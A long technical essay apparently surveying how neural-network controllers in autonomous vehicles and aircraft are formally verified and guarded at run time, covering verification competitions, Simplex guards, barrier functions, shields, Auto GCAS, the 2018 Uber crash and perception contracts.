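False claims of proof are the more dangerous kind of error and the harder one to catch. The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer cases, while alpha-beta-CROWN reported 123. This may be a real advance, but the competition can't confirm it. A tool loses points for a false proof only if a competitor finds a counterexample, and the designers had filtered out the cases in which a standard attack finds one, so a program that printed "proved" every time would have received full marks. As a remedy, Ladner and colleagues name the longer-term goal of requiring tools to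 output proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, outsiders have to trust a verifier's "proved" result or run a different verifier.

Other developers try to support more kinds of network. The tool in *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) also handles networks for graphs, such as models of power grids, and for video. It proved robustness for seven of ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, taking about 36 seconds per clip on average, but its bounds were too loose to decide the other three. It doesn't yet support attention, so it can't handle language models.

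NNV3 has a probabilistic mode for networks too large for exact analysis. Tumlin and colleagues applied it to a small object detector, using 9,230 sampled inputs per property. They found with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.9% of inputs drawn the same way give an output inside the calculated set. This guarantee is statistical because the set may leave out the outputs of some inputs, but the tool reports it in the same format as a proof. By the zero-failure bound, about 6,900 tests with no failures would support a similar claim.

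### From the network to the whole loop

A controller's outputs matter because of what they do to the vehicle. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes verifying a network alone from verifying a control system that contains one, where the property concerns the state of the machine. In Akinwande and colleagues' notation, the state one step later is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\bigl(F(x_t)+B\,u(x_t)+\epsilon_t\bigr)\,\delta$$

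where *F* describes how the state changes by itself, *u* is the network's command, *B* describes the command's effect, *ε* is a bounded disturbance and *δ* is the length of the step.

Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states. It calculates a set containing every command the network could give in those states, then applies the model's equation to both sets to get a set containing every possible next state. It repeats this up to a chosen time. If none of the state sets overlaps the unsafe region, no trajectory in the model can reach that region at any of those steps. Continuous-time tools also enclose the motion between steps.

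Errors in the computed bounds can grow quickly over repeated steps. Suppose *x* is a cart's signed distance from a centre line, a network commands *u* = −*x*, and each step moves the cart by half the command. The true distance halves every step. If *x* starts anywhere between −1 and 1, interval arithmetic puts the command between −1 and 1 too. If the calculation ignores the command's dependence on *x*, it puts the next position anywhere from −1.5 to 1.5. The range grows by half at every step, so after ten steps it extends to about 58 on either side of the line. The cart is actually within 0.001 of the line by then, but the bounds are too loose to prove that it stays close.

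Linear bounds preserve the dependence of *u* on *x*, and with well-chosen slopes they give the exact answer here. Real vehicles have several state variables and nonlinear equations of motion, so some error remains at each step, and the next step starts from the enlarged set.

Akinwande and colleagues describe two families of tools for this problem. One passes sets forward step by step, which is fast but loses too much precision. The other encodes the network and the motion as one large optimisation problem, which is more precise but doesn't scale to large networks. Their method, CLIPPER, treats all the time steps as a single graph and applies branch and bound to the network and the equations of motion together, so it keeps the connections between steps. They report significant improvements over earlier tools but still call scale the central obstacle. Existing tools can't yet handle the network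 sizes and nonlinear motion of real autonomous machines.

The benchmarks in the field's own competition, ARCH-COMP, have tiny controllers and small starting sets. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) applied four tools to the same 12 benchmarks as the year before. A cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and a controller that drives a simple car model to a target has one layer of 500. The simple car starts in a square with sides of 0.05 m, taking the units as metres, and its heading varies by 0.01 radians. Covering a 10 m by 10 m area and every heading with sets of that size would take about 25 million separate proofs.

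In the cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead suddenly starts to brake. For the next five seconds, the car controlled by the network must keep a gap of at least 10 m plus the distance it would travel in 1.4 seconds at its current speed. The network receives the car's speed, the gap and the relative speed, and issues a new command every tenth of a second, so a proof has to cover 50 consecutive commands.

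The numbers in the benchmark make this easier than it sounds. The lead car brakes at only about 2 m/s². The gap is at least 79 m at the start, and the required gap at 30 m/s is about 52 m. A car that held its speed would still have a gap of about 67 m after five seconds, and would break the rule only after about six and a half seconds. A proof of this property therefore shows that the network doesn't do something reckless, such as accelerate hard, but not that it brakes in response to the car ahead. To show that, the analysis would have to cover a longer period or start with a smaller gap, and either change would make the proof harder.

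### Robustness and correct perception

ACAS Xu suits these methods because its inputs are physical quantities, so an engineer can write "intruder directly ahead" as a range of angles. Nobody can define "image containing a pedestrian" in pixel values, and the same is true of Pai's No Entry signs. For image networks, researchers therefore usually prove local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular image alters the network's answer.

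Local robustness doesn't imply that the answer is right. A network that labels every picture "empty road" is perfectly robust. Researchers therefore also report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. Training that makes a network provably robust to larger changes also makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained to make such proofs easier, on a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When each colour value could change by up to 2/255 of its range, one network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0%. When the allowed change was 8/255, the corresponding network had an accuracy of 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%.

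Even the certified figure applies only to test images, which people have already labelled. A new picture from a car's camera has no label, so a verifier can at best show that the network gives similar pictures the same answer, not that the answer is correct.

The changes that verifiers can handle are also very small. One benchmark for indoor robots tests whether a network still recognises an object when the camera moves on the order of 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved 99 of the 100 cases, but a robot travelling at 1 m/s covers 0.01 mm in a hundred-thousandth of a second. Low sun, fog and an unusual coat all change an image far more, and in ways that a limit on each pixel doesn't describe.

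Researchers have partly solved this problem by training a second network to generate camera images from a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and four values that control the surroundings. They then join this network to the one under test. The combined network's inputs have a physical meaning, so researchers can specify that the estimated distance must stay close to the real one. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN solved 20 of 21 such cases, proving the property in eight and finding violations in 12. The proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so someone still has to show that these resemble images from a real camera.

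Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a verified property of a model gives practical assurance only when it is connected to the surrounding system's requirements. That connection is fairly short for ACAS Xu. For a pedestrian detector, it would have to lead from "small pixel changes don't alter the label" to "the car doesn't hit anyone", and most of the intermediate steps are missing.

### Computer arithmetic and the motion model

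Many verification methods treat a network as a function on real numbers. A computer stores each number to a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation. Consider a network that computes

$$y=\text{ReLU}(x+10^8)-10^8$$

for *x* between 1 and 2. In exact arithmetic *y* equals *x*, so a verifier can prove that *y* is always at least 1. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart. Adding *x* changes nothing, and the computer outputs 0 every time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the program violates the property on every input.

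Normal training rarely produces weights like these, and rounding errors are usually tiny. The errors matter when an output lies very close to a limit, or when someone has designed the network to make a verifier give a wrong result. They also affect the verifiers themselves, most of which use rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic is too slow. Katz and colleagues regularly measured their accumulated rounding error and reset the calculation if the error exceeded one in a million, but they admitted that this did not guarantee correct results.

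The competition changed its rules because of rounding. Earlier rounds accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample overturns a claimed proof only if it violates the exact property when the organisers run the network on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still give different results on another computer. The developers of PyRAT, which came third, say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

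Engineers also often compress a network before they install it, by storing its weights with fewer digits. The compressed network is a different function, so a proof about the original doesn't apply to it. NNV3 can account for this rounding by treating each weight as a range of possible values. In a test on images of handwritten digits, Tumlin and colleagues let the weights of one layer vary by an amount corresponding to 8-bit storage. They proved that 69 of 100 images kept their correct label, while an earlier method proved this for 13. They don't yet model the rounding that occurs while a compressed network runs.

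Closed-loop proofs also depend on the equations of motion. One aircraft benchmark in ARCH-COMP assumes that the intruder flies straight and level and that the pilot responds to the advice within set limits, so a proof does not cover an intruder that climbs. In VNN-COMP, alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 80 cases about the stability of a small drone. To keep the mathematics simple, the designers had replaced the drone's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them. The proofs therefore apply to the imitation, and whether a real drone is stable depends on how closely the imitation matches the equations.

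A tool can also introduce a mismatch. According to Sasaki and colleagues, immrax, one of the four tools in ARCH-COMP, can analyse only controllers that respond continuously, so it ignores the delay between commands in the benchmarks. A controller that is stable when it reacts instantly can be unstable when it reacts ten times a second, so a proof for one version doesn't cover the other.

### A two-step alternative

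Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, conclude from problems like these that existing work cannot deliver provable guarantees. They give three main reasons: the surroundings are open and uncertain, the networks are too large and complex to analyse, and methods from conventional software don't transfer well. Traditional verifiers already struggle with a few thousand lines of code. Test coverage measures rely on each variable having a meaning, and a neuron usually has none that people can state. They add that Conservative Bayesian Inference requires a belief that the network is free of faults, and that failures are too easy to find in a trained network for anyone to believe this.

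Their remedy has two steps. Engineers first analyse and test the complete system, largely in simulation, to see how its parts interact and which network failures would be dangerous. They then examine the network by itself and estimate how often it fails under the conditions of use. A formal method is supposed to connect the two steps by converting a requirement on the whole vehicle into an allowable failure rate for the network, and by using evidence about the network to support a claim about the vehicle. Pai's derivation of a limit on missed airport signs is a small example of converting a vehicle requirement into an allowable failure rate.

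Under this plan, exact proofs are one tool among several. Developers first search for failures and for decisions that people can't make sense of, then improve the network, and use formal verification only when those searches find nothing more. The statistical guarantee comes last, once improvement has stopped. Bensalem and colleagues present this as a programme of research, and the link between the levels is its least developed part. For instance, a camera network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, so its per-frame failure rates can't simply be multiplied together.

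The claim that nothing so far is provable is too strong for single properties. Apart from the question of rounding, the ACAS Xu results are proofs that hold for every input in the stated range. The claim is much more convincing for the safety of whole vehicles, and the later competitions support it there. By 2026, verifiers could finish in two minutes what once took days, but the closed-loop benchmarks still used controllers with a few hundred neurons.

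A guarantee about the failure rate, rather than about every input, is also subject to the limits of testing. An exact proof is available for a small controller with physical inputs, and it gives a stronger guarantee. For a camera network, a measured failure rate is probably the best a developer can offer at present, and tests can't establish a very low one.

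## Guarding an unverified controller while it runs

If engineers can't prove that a learned controller always behaves safely, they can put a guard between it and the motors. They then need proofs only about the guard. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that these proofs stay valid when the developer changes the controller.

### The Simplex architecture

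Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed it for testing new controllers on safety-critical systems and for updating control software while the system is running.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose a company has a fast program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that it has proved correct. The fast program gets the list first and may only rearrange the entries. A small verified routine then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The output is always correct, even if nobody understands the fast program.

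Steering a machine is harder, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is the right one. Sha's solution is to test only whether the machine could still recover afterwards. The cycle has four steps:

1. The learned controller reads the sensors and proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would reach by following that command until the next check.
3. The switching rule determines whether the fallback controller, which is simple and verified, could still keep the machine safe from that state.
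4. If it could, the learned controller's command goes to the motors. Otherwise the fallback controller takes over.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal control software is complex and performs best, while a second controller uses control laws from the 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. Under the normal software, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the older laws can handle.

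A correct guard can still fail if the computer it runs on is badly configured. Sha therefore wants engineers to verify that faults in the complex software can't corrupt the guard, that the guard always runs on time, and that the simple component keeps working despite a stated list of faults. For example, a network that shares a processor with its guard could occasionally use all the processor's time and keep the guard from running on time, without issuing any unusual command.

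### When the guard has to switch

The central proof obligation is to show that the monitor switches while the fallback can still keep the system in the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 mph. It hasn't hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. They distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the smaller safe set, which contains the states from which the system can avoid ever breaking one.

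When the quarry drone flies towards its fence at ground speed *v*, it is in the safe set if its distance *d* from the fence is at least its stopping distance, *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*. With the earlier values of 0.5 s for the delay *τ* and 4 m/s² for the braking *a*, the stopping distance is 60 m at 20 m/s, 36 m at 15 m/s and 6 m at 5 m/s.

Suppose the guard checks ten times a second, and the drone is 38 m from the fence at 15 m/s. If the network outputs a command to hold that speed, the drone will be 36.5 m from the fence at the next check and will need 35.6 m to stop, so the guard accepts the command. If the command is to accelerate at 4 m/s², the drone will still be about 36.5 m away but will need 37.3 m to stop, so the guard rejects the command and brakes. The drone has room to brake because the guard ensured this at the previous check. Repeating this argument from one check to the next proves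 that the drone never crosses the fence, whatever the network outputs, as long as the drone starts in the safe set and the numbers in the formula are right.

A simpler guard might always intervene at 60 m. That is enough at 20 m/s, but a tailwind that raises the ground speed to 25 m/s increases the stopping distance to

$$25\times0.5+\frac{25^2}{2\times4}\approx 91\ \text{m}$$

and the drone stops about 31 m outside the fence. A guard that measures ground speed and applies the formula would intervene at 91 m and keep the drone inside. The fixed distance also wastes space in calm weather. In a quarry 300 m square, a 60 m margin on every side leaves only 36% of the area for surveying, whereas the formula lets a drone that slows to 5 m/s fly within about 6 m of the fence.

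Few machines have a safe set that can be written in one line. For complicated machines, computing the safe set in advance may be impossible or may give a region much smaller than the true one. The guard can instead simulate the fallback at every check and accept a command only if the simulated path reaches a state known to be safe, such as hovering, without breaking a rule. Hobbs and colleagues note that, surprisingly, the fallback then no longer needs verification. If the fallback fails to find a new escape path, the guard follows the last path that passed, so even a neural network can propose the paths.

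The guarantee then depends on the simulation, which becomes less accurate the further ahead it runs. Most simulations also check only separate moments. At 20 m/s, checks half a second apart leave 10 m gaps, which could contain a power line.

### Control barrier functions

Switching to full braking is abrupt. A control barrier function lets the guard alter the command as little as possible instead. It is a function *h* of the machine's state *x* that is zero or more throughout the safe set and negative outside it. If the machine moves according to

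$$\dot x=f(x)+g(x)\,u$$

where *u* is the command, *f* describes how the state changes without it and *g* describes its effect, the guard solves

$$\min_u\ \lVert u-u_{\text{des}}\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\bigl(f(x)+g(x)u\bigr)+\alpha\bigl(h(x)\bigr)\ge 0$$

Here *u*_des is the command the learned controller proposed. The first term of the condition is the rate at which *h* changes, and *α* is an increasing function that equals zero when *h* does. So *h* can fall quickly when the machine is well inside the safe set, but cannot fall at all once the machine reaches the edge.

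For the drone, leaving out the reaction delay, take *h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a* and *α*(*h*) = *γh*. The condition then limits the forward acceleration to

$$u\ \le\ -a+\frac{a\gamma h}{v}$$

The table shows the result for a drone at 20 m/s that can speed up or brake at no more than 4 m/s².

| Distance to fence | Limit with *γ* = 0.5 per second | Limit with *γ* = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 130 m | none | none |
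| 90 m | no speeding up | none |
| 70 m | brake at 2 m/s² or more | none |
| 60 m | brake at 3 m/s² or more | no speeding up |
| 50 m | brake at 4 m/s² | brake at 4 m/s² |

A small *γ* makes the guard intervene early and gently, and a large one makes it intervene late and hard.

To use this method, engineers need equations of motion, a reliable measurement of the state, and a suitable *h*, which is usually the hardest to find. The distance to the fence won't work as *h* because its rate of change depends on the current speed. The command therefore doesn't appear in the condition, and the guard has nothing to adjust.

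The method also fails if the motors are weaker than the equations assume. Suppose a heavy camera reduces the drone's braking to 3 m/s², and the drone is flying at 20 m/s when it is 50 m from the fence. The condition requires braking at 4 m/s², which no available command can achieve. Even at full braking, the drone crosses the fence at 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for when the optimisation has no solution, but here it would take over too late to stop the drone before the fence. A better remedy is to require the condition to hold for every disturbance within stated bounds. If gusts can cancel up to 1 m/s² of the full 4 m/s² of braking, the designer assumes only 3 m/s², and the edge of the safe set at 20 m/s moves from 50 m to 67 m from the fence.

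The Robotarium, a laboratory whose small robots people can program over the internet, has used barrier functions to prevent collisions. Its operators can't verify every program that users submit, so they treat each one as a black box and use the barrier functions to filter its commands. The method suits these robots because a very simple model describes their motion.

### Shields

A shield is a guard computed from a finite model, which has a limited number of states and actions. For each state *s* and action *a*, the model lists every state that might come next, written *δ*(*s*, *a*). The computation starts with the set *W*₀ of all states that break no rule and repeatedly removes those with no safe way forward:

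$$W_{k+1}=\{\,s\in W_k:\ \text{some action } a \text{ has } \delta(s,a)\subseteq W_k\,\}$$

States can't be removed forever because there are only finitely many. In every state that remains, at least one action is certain to lead to a remaining state. The shield allows only those actions, and the learned controller chooses freely among them.

Suppose the distance to the fence is divided into 10 m cells, and the drone flies towards the fence at zero to three cells per step. At each step it can change its speed by one or keep it, and then moves forward at the new speed. The first round removes speed 3 with zero or one cell left and speed 2 with none left, because even a braking drone would cross the fence. The second round removes speed 3 with two cells left, because braking from there leads to speed 2 with no cells left, which the first round removed. A third round removes nothing. If the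 drone is five cells away at speed 2, the shield therefore blocks acceleration, which would lead to speed 3 with two cells left, but lets the drone brake or keep its speed.

Shields work well for rules that are awkward to write as equations, such as "don't enter the landing zone until the other aircraft has left". They can also protect a machine while its controller learns by trial and error. Hobbs and colleagues contrast shielding with penalising unsafe actions during training, which doesn't guarantee safe behaviour afterwards.

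The drawback is the size of the model. With 100 × 100 × 50 positions and 20 speeds in each of three directions, one drone has four billion states, and a second aircraft would multiply that number again. Coarser cells reduce the count, but the model must then include every outcome possible from anywhere in a cell, so the shield blocks more actions.

A shield also protects only against events in its model. If the designer leaves out gusts, a gust can push the drone into a state from which it has no safe action. If the model instead lets a gust push the drone one cell closer at every step, and the drone can't fly backwards, the computation removes every state and the shield allows no actions. The designer then has to give the drone a reverse action or justify a limit on how often gusts occur.

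### Guards with and without machine learning

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system "assuredly guarded" if engineers have assured its guard by conventional means and the guard uses no machine learning to perceive the world or choose its response. A drone that must stay within a set area can qualify, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can locate it and turn it back. Many robots can work inside a similar "virtual cage". If the guard needs a learned component, usually for perception, the system is "unassuredly guarded", which the next section covers.

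They hold that very strong claims are possible when a guard is so well assured that it is probably free of faults. A simple calculation shows why. Let *p* be the probability that the learned controller issues a dangerous command during a flight, and *q* the probability that the guard contains any fault that matters. An accident requires both, so

$$\Pr(\text{accident})\le p\,q$$

If *p* and *q* are both one in 1,000, their product is one in a million. Multiplying the failure rates of two networks is risky because the same condition, such as low sun, might make both fail. Here, though, *q* is the probability that the guard has any fault at all, not the rate at which it fails. A guard without faults works on every flight, including those with low sun, so it doesn't matter which conditions make the network fail.

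A learned guard is already known to have faults, so *q* equals 1 and the bound is no better than *p*. The guard may still prevent most accidents, but only testing can show how many.

The calculation assumes that the controller's failures and the guard's faults have no common cause. If the developers of both used the same outdated map, a fault-free guard program would still enforce the wrong fence. Hardware failures also need separate treatment. A one-in-a-billion claim would require something like *p* at one in 10,000 and *q* at one in 100,000. An assessor could justify that much confidence only for a very small and thoroughly checked program.

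Sometimes designers can change the task to make a simple guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a shuttle bus that runs on an isolated track instead of a shared road, so it doesn't need sophisticated perception.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The best field evidence for guards comes from the F-16 fighter, where the unverified controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting in 2014, repeatedly predicts the path of one escape manoeuvre: roll until the wings are level, then pull up at 5 *g*. It compares that path with a stored terrain map. If the path would hit or pass too close to the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and returns control once the aircraft is clear.

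In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 *g*. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. Around the third call, when the aircraft was less than 3,000 feet above the ground, Auto GCAS levelled the wings and pulled up.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the totals at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such accidents.

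These figures show that a simple, predictable guard can work in a very demanding aircraft. But they come from the system's developers, and a count of rescues omits the times the guard should have intervened and didn't. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the system performed about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests before it entered service. Even if all of them succeeded, the zero-failure bound would show only that fewer than about one in 530 recoveries fails.

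A guard that prevents 98% of crashes is valuable because trained pilots rarely need it. Keeping crashes below one in a million flight hours with such a guard requires a controller that needs rescuing less than once in 20,000 hours. A learned controller that flew towards the ground once every 100 hours would crash about once in 5,000 hours, even with the guard.

Auto GCAS has spread beyond its first aircraft. It reached the F-35 in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects it to protect more than 3,200 F-35s eventually. The US Navy will begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, NEWSru.co.il reports in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

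### Trials with learned controllers

The evidence for guards around learned controllers is much thinner. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), the aerospace company Collins describes a demonstration for Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. A neural network estimated an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a runway or taxiway so the aircraft could steer itself. To provoke failures, the engineers trained one version only on morning images and used it to steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and used it to steer at noon.

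Three monitors estimated the same distance by conventional means, using satellite positioning, image processing and acceleration measurements. A selector chose the monitor with the highest confidence, and another program then commanded the aircraft to keep normal speed, slow down or halt. The command to slow down mattered because an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which leaves time for the estimates to improve.

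Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but gives no failure rates or number of runs. The slides also raise the question of whether a monitor and fallback can be easier to verify than the network. Here the monitors measured exactly what the network measured. Hobbs and colleagues advise against a guard when a simple controller can do the whole job, so the network is worth having only if it steers noticeably better than the monitors could.

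In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a guard on a physical robot that had to follow a path. The robot's learned controller imitated examples of driving, and several trusted controllers could take over from it. During operation, the guard computed the safe set for the current situation and chose among the trusted controllers, which gave the learned controller more freedom than a single fixed region would. The robot stayed safe under injected faults. This shows that the design works outside simulation, though following a path is far easier than driving in traffic.

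Fighter aircraft have also begun to carry AI pilots. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) describes flight tests of AI-capable F-16s with a "human on the loop", a person who supervises and can step in. The 2016 rescue over Arizona shows the limits of human supervision alone, because the instructor saw the danger but could only shout over the radio.

### False alarms, lost performance and new hazards

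Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing crashes last among their requirements, after "do no harm" and "do not interfere". One pilot said during development that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off. In 1995, test pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from these flights that a recovery would not annoy pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A larger margin would protect better against errors in the terrain map, but only if pilots left the system on.

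False alarms can outnumber correct interventions even when each check is very reliable. A guard that checks ten times a second and wrongly intervenes once in a million checks will do so about every 28 hours. If the learned controller makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 hours, the operator will see around 360 false alarms for every correct intervention.

Switching can also cause problems. If the guard returns control as soon as the drone is back in the safe set, the network may immediately steer it toward the fence again, and the two controllers may alternate many times a second. This "chatter" wears out motors and makes the flight rough. Designers can keep the fallback in charge until the danger has clearly passed, as Auto GCAS does, but the learned controller then spends less time in control.

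Researchers disagree about which guards chatter. Hobbs and colleagues associate the problem with switching and recommend barrier functions as a smooth alternative, while Jäger and colleagues say that optimisation-based filters introduce chatter. Both can be right, because a correction that is smooth in the equations may become jerky on a computer that updates at fixed intervals from noisy sensors.

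A guard that acts on wrong information can be more dangerous than no guard. If the navigation system failed, Auto GCAS could roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. It therefore shuts itself off when it detects a fault in a supporting system. It also stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, so it does not protect pilots at those times.

Guards can conflict. One might require an aircraft to climb to avoid a hill while another requires it to stay below the altitude limit of its permitted airspace. One experimental design deals with the most critical threat first, so the aircraft would clear the hill but exceed its altitude limit. A single guard that considers both limits may find a path that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to build.

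A guard can also keep a machine safe without ensuring that it can finish its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that guards for cars mainly check that the car avoids collisions and stays in the permitted driving area. It adds a check that the car can still reach its remaining checkpoints within its budget.

Layered safety systems reduce how often the harshest response is necessary. Bloomfield and Rushby describe nuclear plants in which a limitation system corrects small deviations before the emergency shutdown system has to act. They suggest a similar arrangement for cars, with a learned safety system that changes lanes early and a conventional emergency brake as backup. The main driving software must also take the brake into account, because an otherwise safe manoeuvre might trigger it.

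### When the machine cannot stop

A hovering drone can brake and wait, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving, so its fallback might be to circle in empty airspace. At 25 m/s and a bank angle of 30 degrees, the circle has a radius of about 110 m, so an aircraft flying straight at a fence must start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. If the aircraft doesn't correct for wind, a 5 m/s wind carries the circle 300 m downwind every minute. Circling is safe only while the fuel or battery lasts, so the guard must also keep enough in reserve to land.

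Spacecraft have very little braking power. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a 50 kg spacecraft with a maximum thrust of 0.5 N in each direction. It had to stay at least 0.5 km from another spacecraft in orbit. Ignoring orbital effects, it would need 100 seconds and 50 m to stop from a relative speed of 1 m/s. The guard's fallback was a path into an orbit that stays clear of the other spacecraft without further thrust. At each one-second step, the guard checked whether such a path would still exist after the main controller's command, and took the fallback path if it would not.

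In some situations, a guard has no safe fallback. An aircraft in the last seconds before landing can't stop and may be too low and slow to climb away, so a guard can't guarantee safety by taking over at that point. Either the guard has to act earlier, for instance by blocking the approach unless conditions are good enough to finish it, or the designer has to accept some remaining risk.

### ASTM F3269

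The standards body ASTM turned this approach into a standard for unmanned aircraft in 2017. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), covers aircraft systems more generally. It lets a developer meet safety requirements through runtime assurance instead of assuring a complex function during its design. The guarded function need not have been developed to traditional aerospace standards.

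The guard's components, by contrast, must meet design assurance requirements. ASTM also sets requirements for determining the safe boundaries and how much of the system's behaviour the guard covers. The 2017 version already allowed for several fallbacks, such as one for terrain and another for a no-fly zone. Hobbs and colleagues say the 2021 revision makes it possible to use filters that adjust a command as well as guards that switch controllers.

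Cofer says the larger goal is to persuade the FAA that a developer who follows the standard can keep improving the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft. For a company that retrains its networks every few months, this could be worth more than the original approval. Skipping recertification is reasonable for the properties the guard enforces, since their proof never depended on the network. However, a new network could still fly the aircraft lower over people inside the fence, and a guard that checks only the fence would not prevent this.

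## When the guard depends on learned perception

The F-16's guard uses a stored map and the quarry drone's guard uses satellite positions, but a guard that protects pedestrians usually depends on a trained network to find them. The guard's calculations leave out anyone the network fails to detect.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide the information such a guard uses into a local model and a domain model. The local model lists the nearby objects with their positions and speeds. The domain model describes how things move, including braking, friction and human reaction times. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and check it, but in a driverless car the local model comes from learned perception.

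Suppose a guard accepts a command only if the car could still stop before reaching any object on the perception system's list. If a pedestrian 30 m ahead is not on the list, the guard accepts full throttle. Its calculation is correct and the proof of its software is still valid, but the proof applies only to what is on the list, not to what is actually on the street. Rules such as RSS share this weakness if they get their distances from the same perception system as the main driving software.

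### The Uber crash of March 2018

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Each sensor system had its own classifier, and a priority scheme chose among their outputs. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the sequence of events from the accident investigation.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
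|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | radar |
| 5.2 | other | lidar |
| 4.2 | vehicle | lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | lidar |
| 2.6 | bicycle | lidar |
| 1.5 | unknown | lidar |
| 1.2 | bicycle | lidar |

The tracking software never correctly predicted her path because the classification kept changing. Yet the sensors had detected her early enough for the car to stop. A car that travels at 40 mph, reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s² stops within about 36 m, a distance it would cover in two seconds without braking. At that speed, even the "bicycle" reading 2.6 seconds before impact would have left room to stop.

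A guarantee that the car doesn't hit anyone assumes that the local model contains every road user, with a usable position and speed. The failure here was in that assumption, not in the property or the stopping-distance arithmetic. A useful guarantee would have had to state the assumption and specify what the car does while a classification is unstable.

One remedy is a guard that doesn't classify objects. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that a safety system could treat all solid objects alike and keep a cautious box around each one. Such a guard would not have had to distinguish a vehicle from a bicycle, but it would raise more false alarms. They expect its simpler model to be more trustworthy but say that credible evidence for this is hard to provide. They also call Uber's way of combining sensors particularly poor. Developers now use better methods, but nobody knows how to assure those either.

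### Perception contracts

Engineers can't specify a pedestrian in pixels, but they can specify how large a perception error the rest of the system can tolerate. A perception contract does this. For each true state *x* of the machine, it gives a set *M*(*x*) of acceptable estimates. Let *h* be the perception system, *e* the surroundings, *g* the controller, *f* the equations of motion and *R* the safe set. The contract must satisfy two conditions for every *x* in *R* and every *e* in a stated range:

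$$h(x,e)\in M(x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad f\bigl(x,g(y)\bigr)\in R\ \text{ for every } y\in M(x)$$

The left-hand condition, called conformance, requires the actual estimates to stay within the contract. The right-hand one requires the machine to stay safe with any estimate the contract allows. If both hold, the whole loop is safe.

Suppose a car must start braking when an obstacle is 60 m away, and the contract allows a 10% error in the estimated distance. An obstacle at 60 m may appear to be at 66 m, so the guard has to brake at any estimate of 66 m or less. The proof uses the 10% figure and nothing about the network's weights. But if the network doesn't report the obstacle at all, there is no estimate to correct, and the contract is broken.

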